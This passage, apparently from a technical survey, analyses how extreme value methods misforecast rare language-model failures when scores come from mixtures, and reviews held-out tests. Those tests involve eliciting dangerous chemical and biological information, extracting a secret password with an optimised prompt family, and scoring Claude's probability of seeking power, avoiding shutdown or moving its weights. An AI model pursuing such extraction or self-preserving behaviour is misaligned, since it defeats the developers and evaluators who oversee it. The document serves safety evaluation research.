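The common component may have a lighter tail than a power law. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) studies samples in which most scores have the survival function exp(−lambda·x^tau) and a few come from a power law. The weight w of the power law shrinks as the sample size N grows, because with a fixed weight the power law would always determine the largest scores once N was large enough.

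The result follows from comparing the highest score from each component. Taking lambda as 1, the highest of the common scores is about (log N)^(1/tau), and the highest of the roughly N·w power-law scores is about (N·w)^xi. The power law therefore sets the maximum only if N·w grows faster than (log N)^(1/(xi·tau)). If it grows more slowly, the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, as it would without the heavy component. This can happen even when the number of heavy-tailed inputs in the sample grows without limit.

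For exponential common scores with mean 1 and a power law with a xi of 0.5, the dividing line is at N·w = (log N)². That is about 48 heavy-tailed inputs in an evaluation set of 1,000 (a weight of 4.8%) and about 133 in a deployment sample of 100,000 (0.13%). If the weight is between 0.13% and 4.8%, the heavy component usually sets the worst deployment score but seldom the worst evaluation score. A weight of 1%, for example, would put ten heavy-tailed inputs in the evaluation set, and their highest score would typically be about 3, well below the common component's highest score of about 7. The evaluation set therefore has to contain enough inputs from a mechanism for some of them to outscore everything else.

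Panov and Morozova also put a ceiling on the heavy component, which is realistic for many failure scores. If the ceiling is well above (N·w)^xi, it makes no difference because the scores seldom reach it. If it is below the highest common score, the heavy component does not affect the maximum. If it is between those two levels, the maximum clusters at the ceiling, and no rescaling gives the maximum a limiting distribution. None of the three extrapolation methods is designed for that case.

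### A rare component with the same shape but higher scores

A mixture can mislead the forecast even when the fitted xi is exactly right. In the earlier lake example, most scores were exponential with mean 1, and one input in 10,000 came from a second mechanism whose scores started at 12. Suppose that the second mechanism's scores start at 15 instead and are exponential with mean 1 from there. Both components have a xi of zero, and so does the mixture. For x above 15,

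S(x) = 0.9999·e^(−x) + 0.0001·e^(−(x − 15)) ≈ 328·e^(−x).

Setting this equal to 1/100,000 gives x = log(32.8 million), or 17.3.

An evaluation set of 1,000 still has a 90% chance of missing the rare component, in which case the Gumbel-tail forecast is still 11.5. The fitted line implies that only one input in 33 million scores above 17.3, which is 328 times too rare. The line has the correct slope but lies 5.8 below the true tail. The crossover is at 9.2, and one input in 5,000 scores above it, almost exactly the same fraction as in the two-Pareto mixture.

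Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that a component of weight w is missing from the evaluation set but appears in deployment:

(1 − w)^m·[1 − (1 − w)^n].

They call the dangerous range the hidden-mode regime, where m·w is well below 1 and n·w is around 1 or more. In this example m·w is 0.1 and n·w is 10, and the probability is again 0.90. The range is wide, since with m = 1,000 and n = 100,000 the chance of such a surprise is above 50% for any weight between about 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 1,500.

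Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error in this situation into the ordinary error for the common component and a gap, the amount by which the highest rare score in deployment exceeds the highest common one. Here the expected gap is about 5.8. The Gumbel-tail method usually forecasts too high, by about 1.5 at this ratio of n to m, which offsets roughly a quarter of the gap. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve instead of a straight line would not reduce the gap.

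The forecast is not much better in the other 10% of cases, when the set usually contains exactly one rare input. Suppose this input scores 16 and the other nine of the top ten scores are at their theoretical positions, from 6.9 down to 4.7. The least-squares line through these ten points is much flatter, and its forecast for one in 100,000 rises from 11.5, which was 5.8 too low, to about 40, which is about 23 too high. Schwarzer and Niekum expect this instability whenever m·w is around 1. Once the set contains many more than k rare inputs, the top k scores normally all come from the rare component and the forecast stabilizes, but at this weight that would require an evaluation set of several hundred thousand inputs.

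### Light components that look heavy

In the mixtures so far, the forecasts are usually too low. Mixing can also make them too high. Suppose that 90% of inputs have exponential scores with mean 1 and 10% have exponential scores with mean 5:

S(x) = 0.9·e^(−x) + 0.1·e^(−x/5).

The true xi is zero. At high levels only the second term matters, so one input in a million scores above 5·log(100,000), or 57.6.

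The effect on POT is easy to calculate if the evaluator fits the curve by matching moments, which means choosing xi and sigma so that the curve has the same mean and variance as the excesses. The formulas are

xi = ½·(1 − mean²/variance) and sigma = mean·(1 − xi).

The variance of an exponential distribution equals the square of its mean, so a single exponential component gives a xi of zero. In a mixture, the difference between the component means raises the variance above the square of the overall mean, so the fitted xi is positive. With the threshold at 2, for example, about 65% of the exceedances come from the first component and 35% from the second. Exponential excesses have the same mean above any threshold, here 1 for the first component and 5 for the second, so the mean excess of the mixture is about 2.42. The variance is about 13.2, more than twice the square of the mean, and the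 fitted xi is 0.28.

| Threshold | Share of exceedances from the second component | Fitted xi | Forecast for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (top 19%) | 35% | 0.28 | 180 |
| 4.5 (top 5%) | 81% | 0.11 | 82 |
| 11.5 (top 1%) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 58 |
| True value | – | 0 | 58 |

These figures contain no sampling noise, so a larger evaluation set would correct the first two rows only if the evaluator also raised the threshold. Maximum likelihood has the same tendency, because the likelihood rises as xi increases from zero whenever the mean squared excess is more than twice the square of the mean excess. This is always true of a mixture of exponentials with different means.

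The crossover in this mixture is at 2.7, and more than one input in ten scores above it, so the forecast is misled by an evaluation set with many scores on both sides. The exceedances above a low threshold fall steeply at first and then more slowly, and a generalized Pareto curve with a positive xi can fit that bend. But that curve follows a power law and continues to flatten, whereas the true tail becomes a straight exponential. Raising the threshold to the top 1% removes the bias, but with 1,000 inputs it leaves ten exceedances and a standard error for xi of about 0.3, as large as the bias it removed. The Gumbel-tail method would do well here because nearly all of the top ten scores it uses come from the second component, and it correctly assumes that xi is zero.

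If the means vary over a continuous range with no upper limit, the heavy tail can be real, as in the counterexample with S(x) close to 1/x. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) uses this property to build power-law models of loss sizes from exponential distributions. Einmahl and He (2022), in *Extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data*, show in simulations that differences between data sources can generate a power law. They also find a power law in losses across US stocks, and attribute it largely to some stocks being more volatile than others.

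Whether an evaluator can rely on such a power law depends on how far the variation in component means extends. Suppose that the means in the counterexample stop at 100. The survival function then stays fairly close to 1/x at low scores but bends downwards well before the rare levels, and only about 1 in 270 inputs has a score above 100. A power law extended from the lower scores would put the one-in-100,000 score near 100,000, but the true score is about 530. If prompts differ in how much risk they carry, a positive xi in the pooled scores may reflect those differences and is little evidence of whether more extreme prompts exist.

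### Mixtures that do no harm

Many mixtures leave the forecast almost unchanged, for example when the crossover is much rarer than 1/n. If the heavier component of the two-Pareto mixture had a weight of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the crossover would be at one in 50 million. The one-in-100,000 score would be 17.9, compared with 17.8 if all inputs came from the common component. The heavier component would still matter in a forecast for a deployment of billions of inputs.

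The mixture is also harmless when the crossover is far more common than k/m, because almost all the exceedances then already come from the heavier component. With the original weights and ten million scores, about 95% of the top 50 would come from that component. Most evaluations of language models cannot reach this case.

Mixing power laws with the same xi does not mislead the forecast, even if one mechanism's scores are several times higher than the other's. Above the point where both power laws have started, the sum of two multiples of x^(−1/xi) is another multiple of x^(−1/xi). The sum of two exponential tails with different means is not exponential, which is why the mixture with means of 1 and 5 misled the forecast.

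Einmahl and He (2023), in *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous power law data*, show that the Hill estimator's variance can be substantially smaller when scores come from different distributions than when they are identically distributed. Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler (2026), in *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, prove that the Hill estimator and Weissman's formula remain valid under weaker conditions, which allow for contaminated samples and samples pooled from several populations. The estimates describe the average distribution of all the inputs, which is the mixture an evaluator wants to forecast.

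The main condition is that the average distribution must already be close to its limiting power law at the threshold. Roughly, the two survival functions can't differ proportionally by much more than 1/√k, which is 14% for k = 50. In the two-Pareto mixture, the correction 99/x² falls to 14% at a score of about 26, which one input in 61,000 exceeds. An evaluator using this condition as a rule of thumb would need about three million inputs to get 50 scores above that level.

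The table below summarizes these conditions. Its fourth column compares the fraction of inputs above the crossover with 1/m, 1/n and k/m. Evaluators know m, n and k but usually have to guess the weight and shape of a mechanism they have barely seen, so the table is most useful for working out how a suspected mechanism would affect a forecast.

| Weight | Shape | Location | Crossover | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
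| Small, such as 0.01 | Rarer component has a heavier tail | Similar | Between 1/m and 1/n | Too low |
| Any, even 0.5 | One component has a heavier tail | Heavier component starts much lower | Between 1/m and 1/n | Too low |
| Between 1/n and 1/m | Same | Rarer component scores much higher | Between 1/m and 1/n | Too low if the evaluation set misses it, often much too high if one such input appears |
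| Moderate, such as 0.1 | Both exponential, with different means | Similar | Near k/m | Too high with POT or Hill |
| Any | Power laws with different xi | Similar | Between k/m and 1/m | Too low with Hill, either way with POT |
| Far below 1/n | Any | Any | Much rarer than 1/n | Almost unaffected |
| Large enough to fill the top k | Heavier tail | Any | Much more common than k/m | Almost unaffected |
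| Any | Power laws with the same xi | Both start below the threshold | Irrelevant | Unaffected |

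## How far off the estimate is with a finite number of top scores

For a mixture of power laws, a short calculation gives both the size and direction of the error. In the two-Pareto mixture used earlier, 99% of inputs come from a mechanism with a xi of 0.25 and 1% from one with a xi of 0.5. This time the evaluation set has m = 10,000 scores, so about 100 of them come from the rarer mechanism. The forecast is many times too low even with that many examples.

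### What the Hill estimator measures in a mixture

Take a threshold u above the point where both power laws start. For scores X above u that come from component i, log(X/u) has mean xi_i, as for any power law. The Hill estimator averages these logarithms over all the exceedances, whichever component produced them. On average it therefore returns

s1(u)·xi1 + s2(u)·xi2 + …,

where s_i(u) is component i's share of the exceedances. The estimator is therefore too low until the component with the largest xi supplies nearly all of them.

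The table applies this to the example. The last two columns use Weissman's formula to forecast how many inputs per million score above 100.

| k | Threshold | Exceedances from the rarer component | Average Hill estimate | Forecast above 100, per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 3% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.006 to 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.23 | 10% | 0.274 | 0.036 | 0.002 to 0.28 |
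| 10 | 6.07 | 27% | 0.318 | 0.15 | under 0.001 to 4.3 |
| True value | – | – | 0.5 | 1.01 | – |

With k = 100, for example, the forecast is 0.01 × (100/3.23)^(−1/0.274), or 3.6 in 100 million, and the true chance is 28 times higher. A deployment of ten million inputs would contain about ten scores above 100, but the evaluator would expect none.

To raise the average estimate to 0.45, the evaluator would need a threshold that only one input in 32,000 exceeds. Getting 100 scores above that threshold would take 3.2 million inputs.

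### Why the confidence interval misses the true value

The usual 95% interval for xi is the Hill estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the estimate divided by √k. For k = 100, the interval is 0.220 to 0.328. With these two values of xi, Weissman's formula gives chances of 1.7 in a billion and 2.8 in 10 million of scoring above 100. The true chance is 3.6 times the larger of these.

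This interval only allows for how much the estimate would change if the evaluator drew another 10,000 inputs. But roughly a tenth of the top 100 scores in any such set would come from the rarer mechanism, so the new estimate would also be close to 0.27. If many evaluators did this, only about one in ten of their intervals would contain the true chance. More data at the same threshold makes matters worse, because the interval narrows around nearly the same estimate. With a million inputs and k = 10,000, the interval for xi is 0.274 ± 0.005.

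The interval for k = 10 does contain the true chance, but its ends differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in xi. A theorem in *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Beirlant, Joossens and Segers, 2009) implies that the relative error in a forecast probability is roughly the relative error in xi times the logarithm of how many times rarer scores above the target are than scores above the threshold. Scores above 100 are about 10,000 times rarer than scores above the k = 100 threshold, and the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. A 5% error in xi would therefore change the forecast probability by about half.

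### The same bias in general theory

Statisticians have a general theory of how fast a tail approaches its limiting power law. Let Q(t) be the score that one input in t exceeds. For an exact power law, log Q(ty) − log Q(t) equals xi·log y. The condition called second-order regular variation, which Neves and Xu (2025), in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, state in nearly this form, adds a correction:

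log Q(ty) − log Q(t) ≈ xi·log y + A(t)·(y^rho − 1)/rho.

A(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, and rho, which is zero or negative, determines how fast. A(t) falls tenfold each time the scores become ten times rarer if rho = −1, but hardly falls if rho is close to zero.

The bias of the Hill estimator is then about A(m/k)/(1 − rho). Belzile and Davison give the usual form of this result, which is that if √k·A(m/k) approaches a constant lambda, then √k times the estimator's error approaches a normal distribution with mean lambda/(1 − rho) and variance xi². *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) derives the factor 1/(1 − rho) by replacing the exceedances with exact Pareto variables that carry the correction, and the factor is the average of (y^rho − 1)/rho over those variables.

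The two-Pareto mixture fits this theory. Its survival function, 0.01·x^(−2)·(1 + 99/x²), has the Hall–Welsh form

S(x) = c·x^(−1/xi)·(1 + b·x^(rho/xi) + …),

with xi = 0.5, b = 99 and rho = −1. For any two power laws, rho is −(alpha1 − alpha2)/alpha2, where alpha is 1/xi and the second component has the heavier tail. This equals 1 − xi2/xi1.

The error in the example is large because the coefficient of 99 makes A(t) equal to −4,950/t. Rho is −1, the value that several procedures for choosing k assume by default. If the two components had equal weights, rho would still be −1 but A(t) would be −1/t. With the threshold at the top 1% of scores, the Hill estimator would then be too low by only 0.005, compared with 0.226 in the example.

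The number 4,950 is also the rarity of the crossover level, and the theory describes the bias well only at thresholds much rarer than that. At a threshold of one in a million, it predicts a bias of −0.0025, close to the exact figure of −0.0024. At one in 100, it predicts −25, which would make the estimate of xi about −24. That is impossible because the Hill estimator can never be negative. An evaluator who knew rho exactly but not the coefficient would have no warning that the theory fails at such common thresholds.

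### The shape that peaks over threshold fits

POT has a similar problem, but its bias follows a different path. When the threshold is finite, the generalized Pareto curve that best matches the excesses usually has a different xi from the limiting one. Statisticians call this a penultimate approximation. Its xi at threshold u is r′(u), the slope at u of

r(x) = S(x)/f(x),

where f is the density of the scores. For an exact generalized Pareto tail, r is a straight line with slope xi, so the penultimate and limiting values agree. For other tails, r′ changes with the threshold. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) points out that the maximum likelihood estimate then aims at a target that moves with the threshold too.

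The fitted xi can give much better forecasts than the limiting one. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) reports that, for normal data, the error in approximating the maximum of n values shrinks like 1/log n with the limiting xi and like 1/(log n)² with the penultimate one. Belzile and Davison give an example for the lognormal distribution, whose limiting xi is zero. They set the threshold at the top 10%, fitted a million exceedances by maximum likelihood and got a xi of 0.26. The fitted curve's estimate of the one-in-1,000 value was within 1% of the truth, while the estimate from a curve with the correct limiting xi was 41% too low.

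The table below gives the values for the two-Pareto mixture. Its last column shows the xi that maximum likelihood would reach with unlimited data above the same threshold.

| Threshold exceeded by | Average Hill estimate | Penultimate xi | POT, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| One input in 100 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| One input in 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
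| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

POT is less biased than Hill because it has a second parameter, sigma, which can fit some of the curvature in the tail. With the threshold at one in 100, its estimate of the chance of scoring above 100 is 1.9 in 10 million, about five times too low. But its estimates are noisier. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of xi is 0.13, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.60. This interval includes the true value, but also values so low that scores above 100 would practically never occur.

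The penultimate xi passes 0.5 when the rarer component supplies two thirds of the exceedances, peaks at 0.53 at the threshold that one input in 51,000 exceeds, and then falls back toward 0.5. So at very high thresholds POT slightly overestimates xi in this mixture, while Hill still underestimates it. This agrees with the large-sample bias formulas from Beirlant and colleagues, which for these shapes give a POT bias 0.6 times the size of the Hill bias and opposite in sign.

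### Three sources of error in the straight-line forecast

The Gumbel-tail method does not estimate xi, so its error needs a separate analysis. Schwarzer and Niekum compare the forecast with the highest score among the n deployment inputs and split the difference into three parts:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The unit for each term is the tail's local slope, which is how much the score rises near the top of the evaluation set each time inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer.

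| Term | Cause | Usual effect on the forecast | Do other plotting positions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | The top scores are random but their plotting positions are fixed | Too high | They can remove the average error but not the scatter |
| Curvature | The tail is not exactly exponential | Too low for heavier tails, too high for lighter ones | No |
| Occupancy | The evaluation set has no inputs from a rare, high-scoring mechanism | Too low | No |

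The rank term has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale. It arises because the plotting position i/(m + 1) understates how rare the top scores are on average. The highest score's log rarity is on average about 0.58 greater than its position implies, while for the i-th highest score, with i of 2 or more, the difference is only about 1/(2i). The ten points therefore lie too close together along the rarity axis, and the fitted score rises too fast as inputs get rarer. The rise is also faster because Jones and colleagues predict log survival from the score and then solve for the score, instead of predicting the score directly.

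With ten points and a large evaluation set, the average rank term is 0.06 + 0.318·log(n/m). It is 0.8 when deployment is ten times the size of the evaluation set, and 2.3 when it is 1,000 times the size. When deployment is 100 times the size, the average forecast for an exponential tail equals the expected highest score from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one.

An evaluator can remove most of this average error with Gringorten's plotting positions, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12). Across 49 combinations of k and n/m, they left an average error between −0.42 and 0.20. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive positions that remove the average error exactly, but they depend on k. The scatter is harder to reduce. With ten points, 44 evaluation inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the root-mean-square rank error is 3.2 local slopes with the usual positions and 2.7 with the exact ones. No forecast that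 uses the same ten scores, and shifts and scales with them, can reduce this error below about 2.3.

The curvature term depends on the model. In the running example, the method should use the logarithms of the scores, because each component then has an exponential tail, but the mixture of the two still curves. If the ten highest of 10,000 scores sit exactly at their theoretical values, the fitted line puts the one-in-a-million score at 54, against a true value of 100.5, a shortfall of 0.61 on the log scale. In real samples, the rank effect would raise the average forecast by roughly 0.7 on that scale, since the local slope is about a third. The two errors happen to roughly cancel here, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that such a cancellation may fail when k or n changes, and the scatter remains even when it holds. A rank error of three local slopes would make the forecast wrong by a factor of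 nearly three.

Occupancy has no effect in this example, because the evaluation set contains 100 inputs from the rarer mechanism. In the earlier example, where the second mechanism's scores start at 15, occupancy causes the whole shortfall.

### Choosing k

*A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) notes that the Hill estimator has a large variance when k is small and a considerable bias when k is large. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the straight line's error to be U-shaped in k for similar reasons. A larger k averages over more scores but makes the line cover more of the bend.

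The best k also depends on how far the evaluator wants to extrapolate. The next table gives the average Weissman forecast for two targets in the running example. The typical error, which combines bias and noise, is the root-mean-square error of the log forecast, converted back from the log scale.

| k | One-in-1,000 score (true value 6.07) | Typical error | One-in-a-million score (true value 100.5) | Typical error |
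|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 5% | 35 | factor of 2.9 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 8% | 40 | factor of 2.6 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 9% | 46 | factor of 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 10% | 55 | factor of 2.7 |

Of these four values, k = 1,000 gives the best forecast for the one-in-1,000 score and the worst for the one-in-a-million score. The one-in-1,000 score is only 100 times rarer than the threshold at k = 1,000, so a wrong xi adds little error, and a large k keeps the noise down. The one-in-a-million score is 100,000 times rarer than that threshold, so the bias in xi dominates the error. An evaluator who checked forecasts against held-out scores of moderate rarity would choose k = 1,000, with good evidence. But no k in the table gives a good forecast for the one-in-a-million score, because all the thresholds are below the crossover.

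Many procedures choose k by minimising the approximate mean squared error of xi, which is xi²/k + A(m/k)²/(1 − rho)². Belzile and Davison remark that this seems the wrong aim for estimating a high quantile, though it proved competitive in their simulations. Those simulations estimated the one-in-1,000 value, which is close to the largest value in a sample of ordinary size. In the running example, if A and rho were known, minimising this error would give k = 1 with 10,000 inputs and would give k = 100 only with about seven million.

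The choice can matter a great deal with real data. Belzile and Davison applied the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy, to estimate the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years. Fourteen procedures that fit a generalized Pareto curve gave between 108 and 125 millimetres. Another 21, nearly all based on the Hill estimator, gave between 48 and 348 millimetres.

Splitting the scores into blocks and keeping only the highest score in each does not avoid the problem. Neves and Xu apply a Hill estimator to the largest of these block maxima. At high levels, the chance that a block's maximum exceeds x is nearly proportional to S(x), so each mechanism accounts for about the same share of the high block maxima as of the high scores, and the crossover does not move.

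### What bias-reduced estimators assume

Another approach is to keep a large k and estimate the bias. According to *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026), one line of work estimates rho and the size of A(m/k) from the data and uses them to correct the Hill estimate. Beirlant and colleagues instead build the correction into the curve. Their extended Pareto distribution is

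P(X/u > y, given X > u) = [y·(1 + delta − delta·y^tau)]^(−1/xi) for y > 1,

where tau = rho/xi, and delta measures how far the tail is from an exact power law at the threshold. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Compute the Hill estimate, H.
2. Get an estimate of rho by a separate method.
3. Average (X/u)^(rho/H) over the exceedances. For an exact power law this average would be close to 1/(1 − rho), so any difference is a sign of curvature.
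4. Convert the difference into an estimate of delta, and subtract delta·rho/(1 − rho) from H.

When rho is −1, delta is 24·H times the difference, and the corrected estimate is H + delta/2. In large samples, the correction multiplies the variance of the Hill estimator by ((1 − rho)/rho)². This factor is 4 when rho is −1, so the standard error doubles.

One of the tests by Beirlant and colleagues used a mixture of the same two power laws as the running example, with a weight of one third on the heavier. In samples of 1,000, Hill and POT were severely biased and the new estimator was much less affected. How much the correction helps depends on the weights. In their mixture, one score in three exceeds the crossover, so the heavier component already supplies most of the exceedances. If the evaluator knows rho and there is no sampling noise, setting the threshold at the top 10% lets the correction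 move the estimate in their mixture from 0.43 to 0.48, most of the way to the true value of 0.5. Under the same assumptions, in the running example with k = 100 out of 10,000, it moves the estimate from 0.274 to 0.296, removing about a tenth of the bias.

The method fails there because it assumes a small delta. Its theory requires delta to shrink in proportion to 1/√k, which is 0.1 for k = 100. In the running example, the quantity that delta stands for is 49.5/u², or 4.7 at that threshold. It would fall to 0.1 only at a threshold so high that about one input in 41,000 scored above it.

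A different way of fitting avoids this assumption. *A Simulation Comparison of Estimators of Conditional Extreme Value Index* (2017) notes that a related correction to the Pareto distribution is a mixture of two Pareto distributions, once its error term is dropped. A correction of that form can describe the running example exactly, with a xi of 0.5 and 90% of the exceedances in the lighter part. Fitting it by full maximum likelihood would give an estimate of xi with no bias in very large samples. But with 100 exceedances, this description can hardly be distinguished from a single power law with a xi of 0.27. On average, the correct description improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.2, which makes the observed scores about 1.2 times as probable. Even if rho is known, the standard error of xi is about 0.12, more than four times that of the Hill estimator. In practice the evaluator must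 also estimate or guess rho, which adds error.

A correct xi would not be enough either, as Beirlant and colleagues point out for moderately rare scores. The forecast also has to include delta. If an evaluator knew that xi was 0.5 and extended a plain power law from the k = 100 threshold, the forecast chance of scoring above 100 would be about one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The error arises because the tail falls much faster than its limiting power law between 3.23 and the crossover.

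Real tails may also depart from a power law in a way that no second power law can describe. Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation*, accept that data from nature and business need not follow the second-order condition, and they replace the fixed correction with a flexible curve. When they applied the older correction to Belgian car insurance claims, the corrected xi was about 0.5 when k was 200 or more, and between 0.3 and 0.4 when k was smaller. They add that mixtures at the very top of the tail are quite common in insurance claims. The correction made the change in xi easier to see, but a forecaster would still have to decide which value to use for extrapolation.

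All of these corrections, flexible or not, estimate the shape of the bend from the exceedances, so they can't account for a mechanism that is missing from the evaluation set.

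## How such forecasts have turned out for language models

Held-out tests can show whether such errors occur with real models. A tester scores a large pool of inputs, makes a forecast from a small random part of the pool (the evaluation set), and compares it with the highest scores in the rest. In tests on language models since 2025, some forecasts have been close and others too low by several orders of magnitude. The average error was largest when the evaluation set usually lacked the most dangerous kind of input.

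### One generating prompt for each substance

The main evidence for the Gumbel-tail method comes from Jones and colleagues, who used requests for information about 19 topics involving dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers dropped those that contained a key word from the answer. They scored each query by the elicitation probability of one exact sentence, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku (both from 2024) and their base models.

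Evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. Jones and colleagues compared fitting a line to the top ten scores in the evaluation set with fitting a normal distribution to all of them, which they call the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
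|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word instead of a whole sentence, and the third uses evaluation sets of 1,000 queries.

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the evaluation set had 900 queries and the deployment set had 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts.

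For the second row, Jones and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the forecasts from 1,000 random evaluation sets, which removes most of the noise from the choice of queries. This halved the error, to 0.38. The error was about the same with 1,000 queries per set (0.37) as with 100 (0.40), so the remaining error was probably bias. Either a mixture or a single curved tail could cause such a bias.

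These results are weak evidence about mixtures, because all the queries for a topic were generated with one prompt, a request for a scenario or question that might lead naturally to the answer. These queries were probably more alike than queries from many separate attackers would be. Jones and colleagues also made a separate forecast for each topic, so differences between topics never affected the fitted line.

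In another of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote queries, and the researchers used forecasts to choose which model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecasts, made separately for each model, picked the better one 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. They were right 79% of the time when the true difference was more than two orders of magnitude. In the example the researchers plot, the highest elicitation probability rises faster with the number of queries for Sonnet than for Haiku, which suggests that pooling the two sets of queries would mix tails with different slopes.

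The method did better when Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, although these deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment, the method's forecast was also above 0.5 three quarters of the time.

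### System prompts from 21 domains

The most varied inputs in the same study were about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They described assistants in 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, with 15 different tones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions under these prompts and was scored on the probability that it would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere.

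The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. On questions where no evaluation prompt had raised the probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively.

The domains differed, but each supplied about 5% of the prompts, so even an evaluation set of 100 had less than a 1% chance of missing a given domain. A given combination of domain and tone made up only 1 in 315 prompts, so a set of 100 would miss it 73% of the time. If a few combinations had produced much higher scores than the rest, forecasts from small sets should often have been too low. Forecasts from 100 prompts were too low in only 17% to 31% of cases, so such large effects were probably uncommon. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how the model behaves on open-ended prompts.

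Jones and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The top ten scores depend on which queries are in the evaluation set, which may be too small to show the extreme tail. Evaluation and deployment queries always came from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new applications. The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets. The researchers suggest adding uncertainty estimates to future forecasts and modeling whether the evaluation set captures the tail.

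### A rare kind of prompt, planted on purpose

Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which the evaluation set would usually miss the worst kind of input. The system prompt for a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, contains a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. The user prompts are attempts to extract the password, and each one's score depends on the probability that the model's reply begins with it. Nearly all the prompts belong to four families of moderately effective attempts, and the other 0.32% belong to a fifth family, which an optimisation program had tuned against the model.

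Each password has 935 test prompts, three of which are from the tuned family. A random evaluation set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none of the three, which leaves them all among the 891 deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran versions in which strong prompts were more common, missing, or much stronger than the rest.

| Version of the game | Strong prompts in the evaluation set | Typical error, orders of magnitude |
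|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, larger model (Qwen3-8B) | Often some | 1.1 |
| Original prompts, Qwen3-0.6B | Usually none | 1.8 |
| Evaluation set from the mildest family only, Qwen3-0.6B | None | 3.7 |
| Stricter instructions, four model sizes | Usually none | 4 to 6 |

The first three errors are root-mean-square values and the last is a range of mean absolute errors, so they are only roughly comparable.

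Qwen3-8B leaked the password so frequently that even a small evaluation set often contained prompts that were almost certain to leak it, which made the forecast easier. In the third version, the evaluator had only prompts with leak probabilities below 0.007. The deployment set contained the other four prompt families, including tuned prompts whose leak probability exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

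For the last version, Schwarzer and Niekum wrote stricter instructions and tuned new prompts against them. At three of the four model sizes, the worst prompt for a password worked almost every time. In one unusually bad draw, the forecast for one password was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low. Over 200 random draws for the same password, the root-mean-square error was 5.3 orders of magnitude.

This is the clearest evidence of what happens when an evaluation set misses a mechanism, because the researchers planted the rare family themselves. But they also chose its weight, so the game doesn't show how common such mechanisms are in real traffic.

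### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on prompts that nobody had designed to mislead it. They used WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, in which 85,601 distinct English prompts are marked as toxic in the metadata. They based the score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive words. They made forecasts for eleven models from 44 prompts at a time and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws.

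The median forecast was too low for all eleven models, at least at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the highest probability was 8 times the forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model and 19 to 46 times for the other five. For the Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, the factors were 55, 5, 34, 160 and 246. These factors exaggerate the typical error because they come from each model's worst size. The underestimates are still notable, because with so few prompts the method would tend to forecast too high if the tail were exponential.

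The forecasts might be too low because a single tail curves away from the fitted line, or because most sets of 44 prompts miss a rare kind of prompt that makes an offensive first word very likely. Schwarzer and Niekum did not sort the prompts by kind, so this test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

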